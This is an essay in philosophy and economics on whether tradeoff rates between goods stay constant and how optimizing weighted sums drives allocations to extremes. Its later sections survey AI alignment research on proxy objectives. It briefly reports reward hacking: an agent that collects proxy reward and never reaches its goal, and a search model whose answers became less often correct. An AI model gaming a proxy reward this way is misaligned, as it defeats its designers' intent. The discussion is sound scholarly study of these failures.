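The economist Judith Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should spend much more on this risk, but doubts his way of valuing it. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she points out that Jones must treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the losses of individual lives. He takes his figures from Covid-19 and ordinary safety rules, which don't involve extinction. So she looked at what governments spend on a danger that does, a large asteroid hitting the Earth.

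The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the cost over ten years at a generous $3 billion. She estimates the yearly chance of a collision that would destroy all or a substantial part of the country at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by 12 in a million. Among 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,080 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million.

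Chevalier acknowledges that this estimate is rough. It assumes that each dollar reduced the risk equally, and the implied value would be higher if the programme worked better than planners expected. It also counts every American as a victim even when the asteroid could destroy only a city, and such asteroids make up about 40% of the risk. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million a life, still less than a sixth of Jones's figure.

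Chevalier offers several explanations for the low figure. People may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care about it a great deal but have trouble judging tiny probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, which fits the second explanation better than the first. Countries may also hold back, hoping others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. That could explain why most governments spend almost nothing, but it is less convincing for the United States, which already pays for most of the work. The calculation counts only American lives, so the low figure doesn't come from ignoring foreigners.

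The first explanation would mean that Jones has added up the lives wrongly, while the others would mean that the asteroid budget is a poor measure of what people value. The recommended spending in his model depends heavily on which is right. If a life is valued at $0.75 million, or even $1.2 million, the recommended spending on AI risk is zero in the main case. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, because it also prevents future lives, would instead spend more than Jones recommends. Counting just one future generation the size of the present population raises the recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

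## Whether true tradeoff rates are constant, and which judgments could show it

Surveys reveal tradeoff rates only near the status quo, which leaves open whether the correct rates change further away. A weighted sum using local rates would rank every outcome correctly if the rates were the same everywhere. If they vary, extrapolating far enough from even a perfect survey would lead to errors. Philosophers have debated this since at least 1903, usually by asking whether the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the goods in it.

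### Weighing one principle against another

In *Political Argument*, the philosopher Brian Barry (1965) compared trading equity for efficiency to trading grapes for potatoes. Economists describe such trades with indifference curves. Each curve connects the combinations a person judges equally good, and its slope at any point gives the tradeoff rate there. If the person ranks combinations by a weighted sum of the two goods, the curves are straight lines.

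Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, drew indifference curves for two principles: produce as much satisfaction as possible, and distribute it equally. He expected people to find equality more urgent when there is little of it. Suppose someone ranks societies by total satisfaction multiplied by an equality score from 0 to 1. If a society has 100 units of satisfaction and an equality score of 0.8, satisfaction must rise by about 14 units to make up for a fall in equality to 0.7. An equally good society with a score of 0.2 has 400 units, and a fall to 0.1 requires another 400. A weighted sum would require the same compensation for both falls.

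Unlike money, satisfaction is wanted for its own sake, so the small benefit rich people get from an extra dollar can't explain this curve. But people are used to favouring the poor because a dollar does more for them, and they may carry that habit over to units of satisfaction, where a utilitarian sees no reason for it. Rawls imagines someone who declines to balance total satisfaction against equality because the notions are too abstract to judge with confidence.

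Rawls also doesn't claim that any particular curve is correct. He uses the curves to describe what he calls intuitionism, the view that there are several basic principles and no further rule for weighing them. Two people can accept both principles and still draw different curves. A mathematical function may describe each person's judgments exactly without showing that either person's weights are reasonable. Rawls concludes that an intuitionist conception of justice is "but half a conception".

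He worries that people's weights reflect their circumstances. When people discuss fair wages, those with more ability and education tend to stress skill and training, while those without these advantages stress need. Custom and current expectations also influence everyone's judgments, and intuition supplies no standard for judging custom. This problem affects constant rates as much as varying ones, because if custom has distorted a rate, the rate is already wrong at the status quo, before anyone extrapolates from it.

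Indifference curves are also used in population ethics. *Total* happiness can be highest in an enormous population of barely happy people, while *average* happiness can be highest in a tiny population of very happy ones. In *Moral theory and global population* (1999), Alan Carter argues that neither measure is satisfactory on its own and proposes multidimensional indifference curves between several values, which allow someone to reject both extremes.

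### Goods that change each other's value

G. E. Moore gave the classic argument against adding up values in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and philosophers now call such wholes organic unities. His example is being conscious of a beautiful object. He thought this was very valuable, even though the object has little or no value if nobody perceives it, and consciousness alone may not have much either.

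Suppose a beautiful object is worth 1 unseen, bare consciousness is worth 1, and consciousness of the object is worth 100. The object then adds 1 to a world without observers and 99 to a world with one. Moore insisted that the object itself has the same intrinsic value in both worlds and that the extra value belongs to the whole. But someone choosing between allocations needs to know how much the object adds, which depends on what else is there.

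*Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) lists other candidates. An ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. A life that gets steadily better may be better than one that gets steadily worse, even if the good and bad days add up to the same total. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman also doubts that a good life is just a string of good years. Malicious pleasure is the hardest case for adding values. If one person's suffering counts as −10 and another person's pleasure at it as 3, the sum is −7, which implies that the pleasure makes things better. Most people think it makes things no better, or even worse.

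Philosophers who want to keep the sum have several replies. Heathwood notes that variety and an upward trend usually have good effects, such as preventing boredom, which may explain why people like them. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so malicious pleasure would add no positive value. Michael Zimmerman suggests that "being pleased" is too indefinite to have a value until one specifies what the pleasure is about. The article *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle itself. The reply about effects is convincing for boredom but doesn't help with malicious pleasure, which seems bad even if it has no effects. Kant's and Zimmerman's replies do help, but accepting either means giving up a single weight for pleasure.

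A similar dispute concerns how to test whether something matters morally. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought Smith's behaviour no worse than Jones's, and inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) objected to such arguments in *The additive fallacy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels's inference requires that a factor that matters at all make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this requirement depends on the additive assumption that each factor makes a separate contribution to a total. If factors combine in some other way, a factor can matter a great deal in one setting and not at all in another.

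Choice experiments use the same method as Rachels, with everything else held near the status quo. If the value of an outcome is xy, one more unit of x adds 10 when there are ten units of y and nothing when there are none. A survey of people who have ten units of y will reveal only the first figure. Likewise, the interactions the Santiago researchers found describe only homes similar to the families' own.

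### Balance and discontinuity

Thomas Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) applies indifference curves to goods within a single life, such as knowledge and achievement. On the view he describes, the value of additional knowledge depends on how much knowledge and achievement the person already has. It is worth more to someone who has achieved a lot but knows little than to a scholar who has achieved little else. Hurka concludes that for most people the best life still involves moderate specialization, because trying to be good at everything has costs as well as benefits, so the view need not favour dilettantes.

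Whether the best plan is balanced or specialized can depend on how the goods contribute to value. Suppose someone has 60 hours a week and gains one unit of knowledge (k) from each hour of study or two units of achievement (a) from each hour of work. The best plan is 20 hours of study and 40 of work if the value of their week is √k + √a, but 60 hours of work if it is k + a.

Hurka's view counts directly against constant rates, because knowledge and achievement are not just means to something else. A defender of constant rates could answer that balance is valuable mainly because it prevents boredom or because one skill helps with another. Hurka's view is also a problem for any objective that counts only totals. A society in which half the people have only knowledge and half only achievement can have the same totals as a society of well-rounded people. Such an objective scores the two equally,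 even if it has the right curvature.

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin argued for a sharper break, which he called discontinuity, where enough of one good can be worth more than any amount of another. For example, fifty years of life with close relationships, understanding and accomplishment may be better than any number of years with only slightly more pleasure than pain. A weighted sum can't represent this view, because if each barely pleasant year has any positive weight, enough of them will outweigh the fifty good ones. A curved function can represent it by capping the total value of the barely pleasant years. If n of them are worth 10n/(n + 20), their total value is always below 10, so they can't outweigh fifty good years worth 50.

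Rawls discusses a stricter arrangement called lexical order, in which people must fully satisfy one principle before the next one counts. He puts equal liberty before the principle governing economic inequality. Lexical order works only if the earlier principle makes limited demands. If the first principle were to maximize total satisfaction, there would always be more to do, and the later principles would never matter.

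### Resources and final goods

The best case for constant rates starts from the distinction between resources and final goods. Resources, such as money or free time, are useful for getting other things, while final goods, such as happiness or knowledge, are valuable for their own sake. An extra $1,000 matters less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but perhaps only because it adds less to the millionaire's happiness. An extra unit of happiness could still be equally valuable for both.

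Suppose a person's happiness, in points a year, is 10 ln m plus a constant, where m is yearly income in dollars. Each evening course they take adds a fixed amount of knowledge, which is worth 0.2 points of happiness however happy or learned they already are. The rate between the two final goods is therefore constant. The most they would pay for a course is the sum p whose loss costs them 0.2 points:

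10 ln m − 10 ln(m − p) = 0.2,

which gives p = m(1 − e^−0.02), or about 2% of income.

| Yearly income | Happiness from another $1,000 | Value of a course in happiness | Most the person would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.49 | 0.2 | $396 |
| $40,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 | $792 |
| $400,000 | 0.025 | 0.2 | $7,921 |

In this example, the price of a course rises twentyfold from the first row to the last because money becomes less useful as the person gets richer. The person's values haven't changed, but an analyst who saw only the prices might conclude that knowledge becomes more valuable as people get richer.

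This explanation probably accounts for much of the curvature that economists find, such as richer people offering to pay more for ecosystem services. It also means that much of the value function's shape is psychological, so researchers can study it without asking anyone to judge distant outcomes.

But it supports constant weights only on final goods, while most elicited rates concern resources. The Santiago families traded rent and commuting time for quiet, and the value of a statistical life is estimated from trades between wages and safety. If the distinction is right, these rates should change as people get richer or have more free time, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate them as constants. To use constant weights, an analyst would first have to convert dollars and minutes into final goods such as happiness and knowledge. That conversion needs a curve such as 10 ln m, and nobody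 has data on its shape at incomes far above any that people have had.

Final goods also have no obvious units. If people rate their happiness from 0 to 10, a step from 4 to 5 may not be as valuable as a step from 8 to 9. An analyst could define the units so that every step has equal value, but then each extra unit of happiness has the same value by definition.

The three value functions in the earlier example are all equivalent to weighted sums on some scale, yet they disagree about an outcome with a lot of x and almost no y. V₂ = 11 ln(1 + x) + 11 ln(1 + y) has curvature in x and y, but it becomes the weighted sum 11X + 11Y if the analyst measures the goods as X = ln(1 + x) and Y = ln(1 + y). V₃ = 2√(xy) ranks outcomes in the same order as ln x + ln y, as long as there is some of each good. To choose the right scale, the analyst needs to know the curvature, which the local survey couldn't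 determine.

### Listing the goods more finely

The distinction between resources and final goods doesn't explain why goods seem to interact. In *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that such interactions disappear once one lists everything that ultimately matters. He likes cycling and music, but he doesn't like listening to music while he cycles. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus, which he can't do when he combines them. Similarly, if happiness seems good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, the missing good may be that people get what they deserve.

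Schwarz's basic requirement is separability. If replacing one component of an outcome with another makes that outcome better, the same replacement must make every other outcome better too. When separability fails, he concludes that the list of goods is incomplete. Under some technical conditions, separability guarantees that an outcome's value can be represented as a sum. A commenter on his post pointed out that one of these conditions, a kind of continuity, can fail. If the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might form two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that this could happen but wasn't sure it was a serious problem.

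Schwarz's view gives less support to a weighted sum than it may seem to. He explains in a reply to another comment that values can add up without being proportional to amounts. If the value of one good is the logarithm of its quantity, for example, the tradeoff rate still varies. He also accepts that any ranking of outcomes fits his view, because in the worst case one can treat the whole outcome as a single good. His view therefore can't help anyone decide how good an extreme outcome is.

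A finer list also needs weights for the extra goods, and some of them may never vary in a survey. Suppose a person values an outcome at x + y, plus 1,000 if it contains at least one unit of each good. Every outcome near the status quo of (10, 10) includes the extra 1,000, so it doesn't affect choices between them, and x + y would fit the survey answers perfectly. The fitted function gives the corner (1000, 0) a score of 1,000 and the status quo 20. With the missing term, the status quo scores 1,020, slightly more than the corner. This person's values are a sum of separate goods, as Schwarz recommends, but one of those goods can't be inferred from the survey.

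### Intuitions about large numbers

People often recoil from the extreme outcomes that a weighted sum favours, and several writers think this reaction is unreliable when the numbers are very large. John Broome wrote in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that there is no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. Michael Huemer noted in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that imagining a billion years feels hardly any different from imagining a million. Both were discussing Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better.

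In the bird survey, shoppers offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this shows that feelings don't grow with the size of a problem, so people should multiply instead of relying on how strongly they feel. On this view, people should trust their judgments about one life or one bird over their horror at an outcome involving billions.

Yudkowsky's best-known example compares torturing one person for fifty years with putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. He thinks the specks are worse. In *Circular Altruism* (2008), he supports this with a chain of smaller comparisons. Torturing a googol people (10 to the power of 100) for a second less than fifty years would be worse than torturing one person for fifty years, and torturing vastly more people for slightly less time would be worse again. If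 every such step makes things worse, enough steps lead from torture to dust specks.

The chain is a serious problem for Griffin's view. Someone who thinks that no number of specks could be worse than the torture has to identify a step in the chain where a harm to some fixed number of people is worse than a slightly milder harm to any number of people. It is hard to believe that there is such a step.

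But the chain doesn't show that each speck counts equally. Suppose the torture has a badness of 100. If each speck has a badness of 1, it takes 101 specks to outweigh the torture. If n specks together have a badness of ln(1 + n), it takes about 3 × 10^43. Both functions satisfy every step of the chain, since total badness grows without limit in both. Yudkowsky's number of people is so large that his verdict follows from either function.

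A better argument for equal weights is that people have separate lives. One person's pain hurts just as much whether or not a billion others are in pain, which is a good reason to count each person equally. This reason is weaker for goods that don't belong to separate individuals. The last thousand members of a species may matter more than another thousand in a population of millions, and the ten-thousandth copy of a book adds less to the world's knowledge than the first. Even where each unit counts equally, multiplying can't correct a wrong starting value, such as an unreliable price per bird.

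The argument about large numbers is also weak when an outcome is extreme because something is missing. Nobody can picture a thousand times as much happiness as people have now, but most people can imagine a life without friends or without any understanding of the world. Yudkowsky wrote that losing just one dimension of human value could make the future worthless, as quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future without boredom, in which people replay a single perfect experience forever. He recommends multiplying, but doesn't think that enough of one good can always make up for losing another.

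Even an unreliable reaction to an extreme outcome can be better evidence than a reliable judgment about an ordinary one. Suppose someone thinks a weighted sum and a curved function are equally likely to be right. The two functions agree about all the ordinary choices that people have judged, so those judgments don't favour either. But an extreme outcome is good according to the weighted sum and bad according to the curved function. Suppose people would recoil from such an outcome 90% of the time if it were bad and 60% if it were good. If they do recoil, the probability that the curved function is right rises from 50% to 60%.

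That is a modest change, but the ordinary judgments produced none. A repellent implication is therefore some evidence against a rule, unless people would recoil equally often from good and bad extremes. A defender of the weighted sum can still argue that it deserved better odds at the start because it is simpler. That may be a good argument, but distrust of people's judgments about large numbers doesn't support it, because if people can't judge the value of a billion lives, they also can't confirm that it is a billion times the value of one.

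### The reversal test

People may also dislike an extreme allocation just because it is unlike the present. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad should also consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the current level is best. If they can't, they may just be attached to the status quo. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it, but few want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were ideal.

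They also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can prevent this with a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Most people would want the treatment. Later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. If people wouldn't then want to undo the treatment, they can't easily object to the same improvement when there is no chemical.

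The test raises some doubt about rejecting every move away from today's mix of goods. Curvature can provide the explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for, but only if the status quo already has the best balance of goods. Under V₃, the status quo of (10, 10) has a value of 20, while (11, 9) and (9, 11) each have a value of about 19.9. Someone with these values could object to both changes without bias, because (10, 10) has the best balance of all allocations with the same total. A shopper who chose ten of each has plausibly found such a balance. Today's mix of health, knowledge and friendship is much less likely to have it, since nobody chose that mix.

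However, the test gives no special support to local tradeoff rates, because the mug experiments suggest that attachment to the present affects them too. Rawls's remark about custom also applies here. An analyst who ignores people's views of extreme outcomes because those people are attached to the status quo should be equally suspicious of the rates they give at the status quo.

The test also does not determine how far a change should go. It can show that more intelligence would probably be an improvement, but not that people should give up every other good to get as much of it as possible.

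### Where value systems diverge

People who disagree about ultimate values can still give the same answers to ordinary questions. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, the lines share a route, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Further on, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But Alexander suggests that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might mean spending all one's time singing songs of praise.

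Carlsmith gives the example of two views that look almost identical. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would treat a toothache. But suppose they could choose between an empty world and one with 1,000 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. Both score the empty world at 0, but the classical utilitarian scores the other world at 999 and prefers it, while the negative utilitarian scores it at −1 and prefers the empty world. A survey about toothaches would not reveal this disagreement.

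This weakens a hope that Rawls attributes to intuitionists, that impartial people who accept the same principles will weigh them more or less alike. Rawls adds that if people's judgments agree, it doesn't matter for practical purposes whether anyone can explain them. That seems right for wages and taxes, but agreement about ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement about extreme ones. An analyst who averages people's local rates may be combining values that support opposite conclusions about extreme cases.

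Carlsmith relates the problem to extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails because optimizing it leads to unfamiliar situations. He writes that the argument isn't airtight and that its supporters need to say much more about when and why similar values diverge. If tiny differences in values were always disastrous, everyone would have to regard almost everyone else's ideal future as worthless, and Carlsmith doesn't believe this. People might also come to agree after enough reflection, but he considers that a strong empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Selfish people, for example, may reflect for a long time and still each want the best for themselves.

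Charlie Steiner takes a more radical view in *Goodhart*, the last post in a series about how AI systems could learn human values. He argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI to find. Humans are physical systems, and an observer has to choose a model of a person to infer what that person wants. Several models may fit equally well but disagree about strange situations, and on Steiner's view no hidden fact makes one of them right. He describes such situations as "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down", and thinks it would be bad to push the world into them. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and new technologies keep appearing.

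If Steiner is right, there may be no correct tradeoff rate at an extreme allocation, and so none to compare with today's. This follows most naturally if correct rates depend on what people prefer. Moore would have disagreed, since he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties. On his view, a correct rate could exist even at an allocation that nobody can judge.

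## What maximizing a weighted sum does to the allocation

A wrong tradeoff rate at a distant allocation does harm only if the world reaches that allocation. Whether an optimizer takes the world there depends on the objective and on the feasible set, which contains the allocations that resources and technology allow.

### Flat limits

Suppose there are 1,000 units of a resource, and each unit can produce one unit of either x or y. The feasible set is every allocation with x + y ≤ 1000 and no negative amounts. If the objective is 1.05x + y, moving a unit from y to x adds 1.05 to the score and subtracts 1, for a net gain of 0.05. This gain is the same for the last unit as for the first, so the optimizer keeps moving units until there is no y left. It ends at (1000, 0), a corner allocation, where at least one good is at its lowest possible level. If the weight on x is 0.95 instead, every such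 move loses 0.05 and the optimizer ends at (0, 1000).

A small survey error can therefore determine which good disappears. If the correct weight on x is 1.05 and surveys are as precise as the Santiago study was about quiet, roughly one survey in four would put the weight below 1, and maximizing the sum would then eliminate the wrong good.

Such near ties are common where people have balanced their goods well. A shopper who can buy either good for a dollar keeps adjusting until another unit of x is worth about as much as another unit of y. Weights fitted to that shopper's judgments give the two goods almost the same value per dollar, so a small error in the weights can change which good gets the whole budget. A change in costs can do the same. If a new technology makes y 20% cheaper, the whole budget goes to y even at a weight of 1.05 on x.

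The same happens with more goods and more limits. Morrison's *Linear programming* gives the general theorem that if the limits are linear and the feasible set is bounded and not empty, a linear objective has a maximum at an extreme point, or corner, of that set. With n goods and m limits on resources, at most m goods are above zero at such a point. Different allocations can tie, but *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) shows that for almost every set of weights, the maximum occurs at a single combination of goods.

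A corner isn't necessarily a bad outcome. If people's values are a weighted sum with a correct weight of 0.95 on x, an optimizer that uses 1.05 achieves a value of 950 instead of 1,000, a loss of only 5%. But if their values follow V₃, the earlier function that multiplies the two amounts, the corner has zero value, and the best feasible allocation has 500 of each good. The survey error is the same in both cases, but the loss depends on curvature that the survey could not measure.

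### Rounded limits

Now suppose that each good becomes harder to produce as its amount grows, so that the feasible set is x² + y² ≤ R². Near the boundary, one more unit of x costs x/y units of y. This cost is low when there is little x and rises as x replaces y. With weights a and b, the optimizer stops where the cost equals the ratio of the weights:

x/y = a/b.

Weights of 1.05 and 1 now give a mix of 1.05 to 1. If R is 1,000, the weighted sum is highest at about (724, 690), and with weights of 0.95 and 1 it is highest at about (689, 725). For someone whose values follow V₃, (724, 690) is as good as 706.7 of each, and the best they could get is 707.1 of each. This person therefore loses less than a thousandth of what they could get, whereas the same error lost them everything under the flat limit.

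Limits of the form x^p + y^p ≤ R^p with 1 < p < 2 lie between these two cases and become flatter as p falls toward 1. Under such a limit, the weighted sum is largest when x/y = (a/b)^(1/(p−1)).

| p | Mix of x to y with weights 1.05 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.63 to 1 |
| 1.01 | 131 to 1 |
| 1 | only x |

A bend in the limit therefore protects y only if it is large compared with the error in the weights.

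Greater power might flatten the boundary of the feasible set, which would matter a great deal. The boundary is curved today partly because resources are specialized. For example, the first teachers who retrain as nurses are probably well suited to nursing, and later ones less so. An optimizer that could easily retrain anyone and rebuild any machine might convert one good into another at a nearly constant rate, with every good drawing on the same matter and energy.

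But power could also enlarge the feasible set without changing its shape. If R grows tenfold, the mix under x² + y² ≤ R² is still 1.05 to 1. Some goods also help produce others, as when healthy people learn more, so eliminating one would reduce the other. However, if specializing in a good makes it easier to produce, the boundary curves inward, and maximizing a weighted sum leads to a corner, where only one good is produced, even with equal weights.

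So it is only a conjecture that power flattens the feasible set. Yudkowsky proposes a related hypothesis, *edge instantiation*, that for most objectives people might give an advanced AI, the maximum lies at an edge of the possible solutions that looks bizarre to them. Akin's eighth law, a rule of thumb from spacecraft design, is that the optimum usually lies away from the extremes. The mathematician John Cook suggests this is because things that are roughly linear in the middle are often nonlinear enough at the extremes to pull the optimum back from the edge. A reader of his post suspected selection bias, since people tend to think of something as an optimization problem only when the answer isn't obvious.

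### Dantzig's diet

Cook adds that an optimum at an extreme point may indicate that part of the model is unrealistic. For example, in 1947 clerks tested George Dantzig's method for solving linear problems, now the standard one, by finding the cheapest diet that meets nine nutritional requirements, choosing from 77 foods. The solution needs at most nine foods. Leaving out the rest does little harm, because foods are mainly a means to nutrition and the requirements ensure enough of each nutrient. Still, the economist George Stigler, who had posed the problem, wrote that nobody recommends such diets, since they ignore taste and variety.

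In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. As he recalls in his 1990 essay *The Diet Problem*, he used a computer to choose from more than 500 foods, within a limit of 1,500 calories a day. The objective was to maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all of its weight counted as filling. Vinegar is actually about 95% water, so its score per pound was about twenty times too high.

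Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because most people have enough sense not to eat too much. Here the figures for bouillon may have been correct, but a constraint was missing. Dantzig limited himself to three cubes, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

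The following menu had two pounds of bran. When his wife Anne limited the bran, the computer replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Dry weight may be a reasonable guide to how filling an ordinary meal is, but the objective counted the last ounce of bran as much as the first, so a more accurate table of foods would not have prevented this. A limit on bran was arguably missing too, since Anne thought that so much would put him in hospital, but each such limit only moves the optimizer to another food. A measure of fullness with diminishing returns would make it less attractive to eat pounds of anything.

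### Goods left out of the objective

Dantzig left salt out of his objective as well as his constraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit something people value. In their model, people care about several goods, but the optimizer maximizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Each good has a lowest possible level, and increasing any good leaves less room for the others. If the optimizer settles on an allocation, every omitted good is at its lowest level.

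If an omitted good is above its minimum, the optimizer can reduce it slightly without affecting the score and use the freed resources to produce a little more of a listed good, which raises the score. So the original allocation was not the maximum. This argument works for any continuous proxy that increases with every listed good, so the omitted goods fall to their minimums even if the proxy is curved or the feasible set is rounded.

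Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If no amount can be negative, the best total is 20, with 5 of each. An optimizer that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two. If the site began with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, this optimization lowers the total from 18 to 14.1.

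Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the damage can be unlimited under a condition known as compactness. Roughly, the condition requires that, for any chosen level of true value, going far enough in any direction makes an allocation either infeasible or worse than that level. Maximizing the proxy then pushes true value below the chosen level if the minimum of an omitted good is low enough.

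In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that optimization makes things worse, because the minimum of the omitted good may not be low enough. It is also too strong, because it excludes every value function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail for those functions too.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible allocation with the highest true value has at least one omitted good above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, at least one omitted good is above its minimum now, and every feasible allocation with that good at its minimum is worse than the status quo, so maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are today.

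In Neth's worked example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither amount can be negative, and the feasible set is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best allocation has about 3.32 of each good. The optimizer's allocation is the corner with no y, where 2^x = 19 and x is about 4.25. The table also includes a larger feasible set, with a limit of 200 instead of 20.

| Status quo | Limit | Value now | Value after maximizing x | Actual Balance |
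|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 20 | 4 | 4.25 | fails |
| (3, 3) | 20 | 6 | 4.25 | holds |
| (3, 3) | 200 | 6 | 7.64 | fails |

Minimal Balance holds in all three cases. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point and on how much the optimizer can produce, and enough growth can make even a lopsided outcome better than the present.

Neth's conditions are clearer than compactness, but Actual Balance is itself a judgment about extreme allocations. Suppose the status quo is (10, 10), the feasible set is x + y ≤ 1000, and the proxy leaves out y. If true value is V₃, Actual Balance holds, because every allocation without y is worthless. If true value is x + y, it fails, because (1000, 0) is better than the status quo. Surveys near the status quo may not show which value function is right. Neth supports the condition by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded,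 perhaps for good reasons. That is plausible for goods such as friendship, but someone who distrusts all judgments about extremes can't rely on it.

### When every good is listed

These theorems concern goods that the objective omits. A weighted sum fitted to a survey usually includes every good in the survey, but its weights are imprecise and it has no curvature. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a proxy that includes the right things but assigns them the wrong relative importance.

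How much of the omitted-goods theorem carries over to listed goods depends on whether reducing a good still raises the score. In the theorem's proof, reducing an omitted good frees resources without lowering the score, so the optimizer always gains. Reducing a listed good does lower the score, so the optimizer gains only if the freed resources add more to the score elsewhere than the reduction takes away. Under a flat limit, goods exchange at a constant rate, so if one exchange raises the score, the optimizer repeats it until the good is gone. Under a rounded limit, the rate worsens as the optimizer continues, and it stops when another exchange would no longer raise the score.

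| Treatment of y in the objective | Result if x + y ≤ 1000 | Result if x² + y² ≤ 1000² |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | (1000, 0) | (1000, 0) |
| One tenth of the weight on x | (1000, 0) | (995, 100) |
| Weights of 1.05 on x and 1 on y | (1000, 0) | (724, 690) |

Because it leaves out curvature, a weighted sum can choose a much worse allocation than the best one even if its weights are exactly right at the status quo. Suppose y is much harder to produce than x, so that the limit is x² + 100y² ≤ 1000². With equal weights, a weighted sum chooses 100 times as much x as y, or about (995, 10). Under V₃, the best allocation has ten times as much x as y, at about (707, 71). V₃ rates the weighted sum's choice as equivalent to 99.5 of each good, and the best allocation as equivalent to 224 of each. The loss is large, although the weighted sum's choice is still far better than the status quo of ten of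 each.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a general result about proxies that include every good but trade them off differently from people. When the feasible set is bounded, maximizing such a proxy always leads to an efficient allocation, where nobody can increase one good without reducing another. But efficiency is the only guarantee, because every efficient allocation, including the one people value least, maximizes some proxy of this kind.

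One of their examples is a restaurant run by an AI system that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The feasible set has a curved boundary, but some objective that increases with both goods is still highest where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. A proxy can lead to the worst allocation of all, and not just the worst efficient one, only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a tilted diamond.

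Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that such proxies are likely. Their theorem allows any continuous objective that increases with every good, and a weighted sum fitted to a survey is a much narrower case. If the feasible set is rounded and the weights are nearly right, maximizing the sum leads to a mixed allocation. In practice, though, even a complete list of goods can fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that when developers rewarded a search model for a sum of several qualities, its answers became cheaper and better grounded in sources but less often correct.

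Another risk is giving weight to things that are only useful as means, such as money. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward M each time it reaches a goal, but then usually has to wait a very long time before it can reach the goal again. The proxy reward also adds M/20 for every step the agent spends at a useful stage on the way. If the wait is long enough, the agent gets the most proxy reward by staying at that stage forever and never reaching the goal.

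### Extremal Goodhart

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people try to maximize it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, including extremal Goodhart, where the measure fails in unfamiliar situations.

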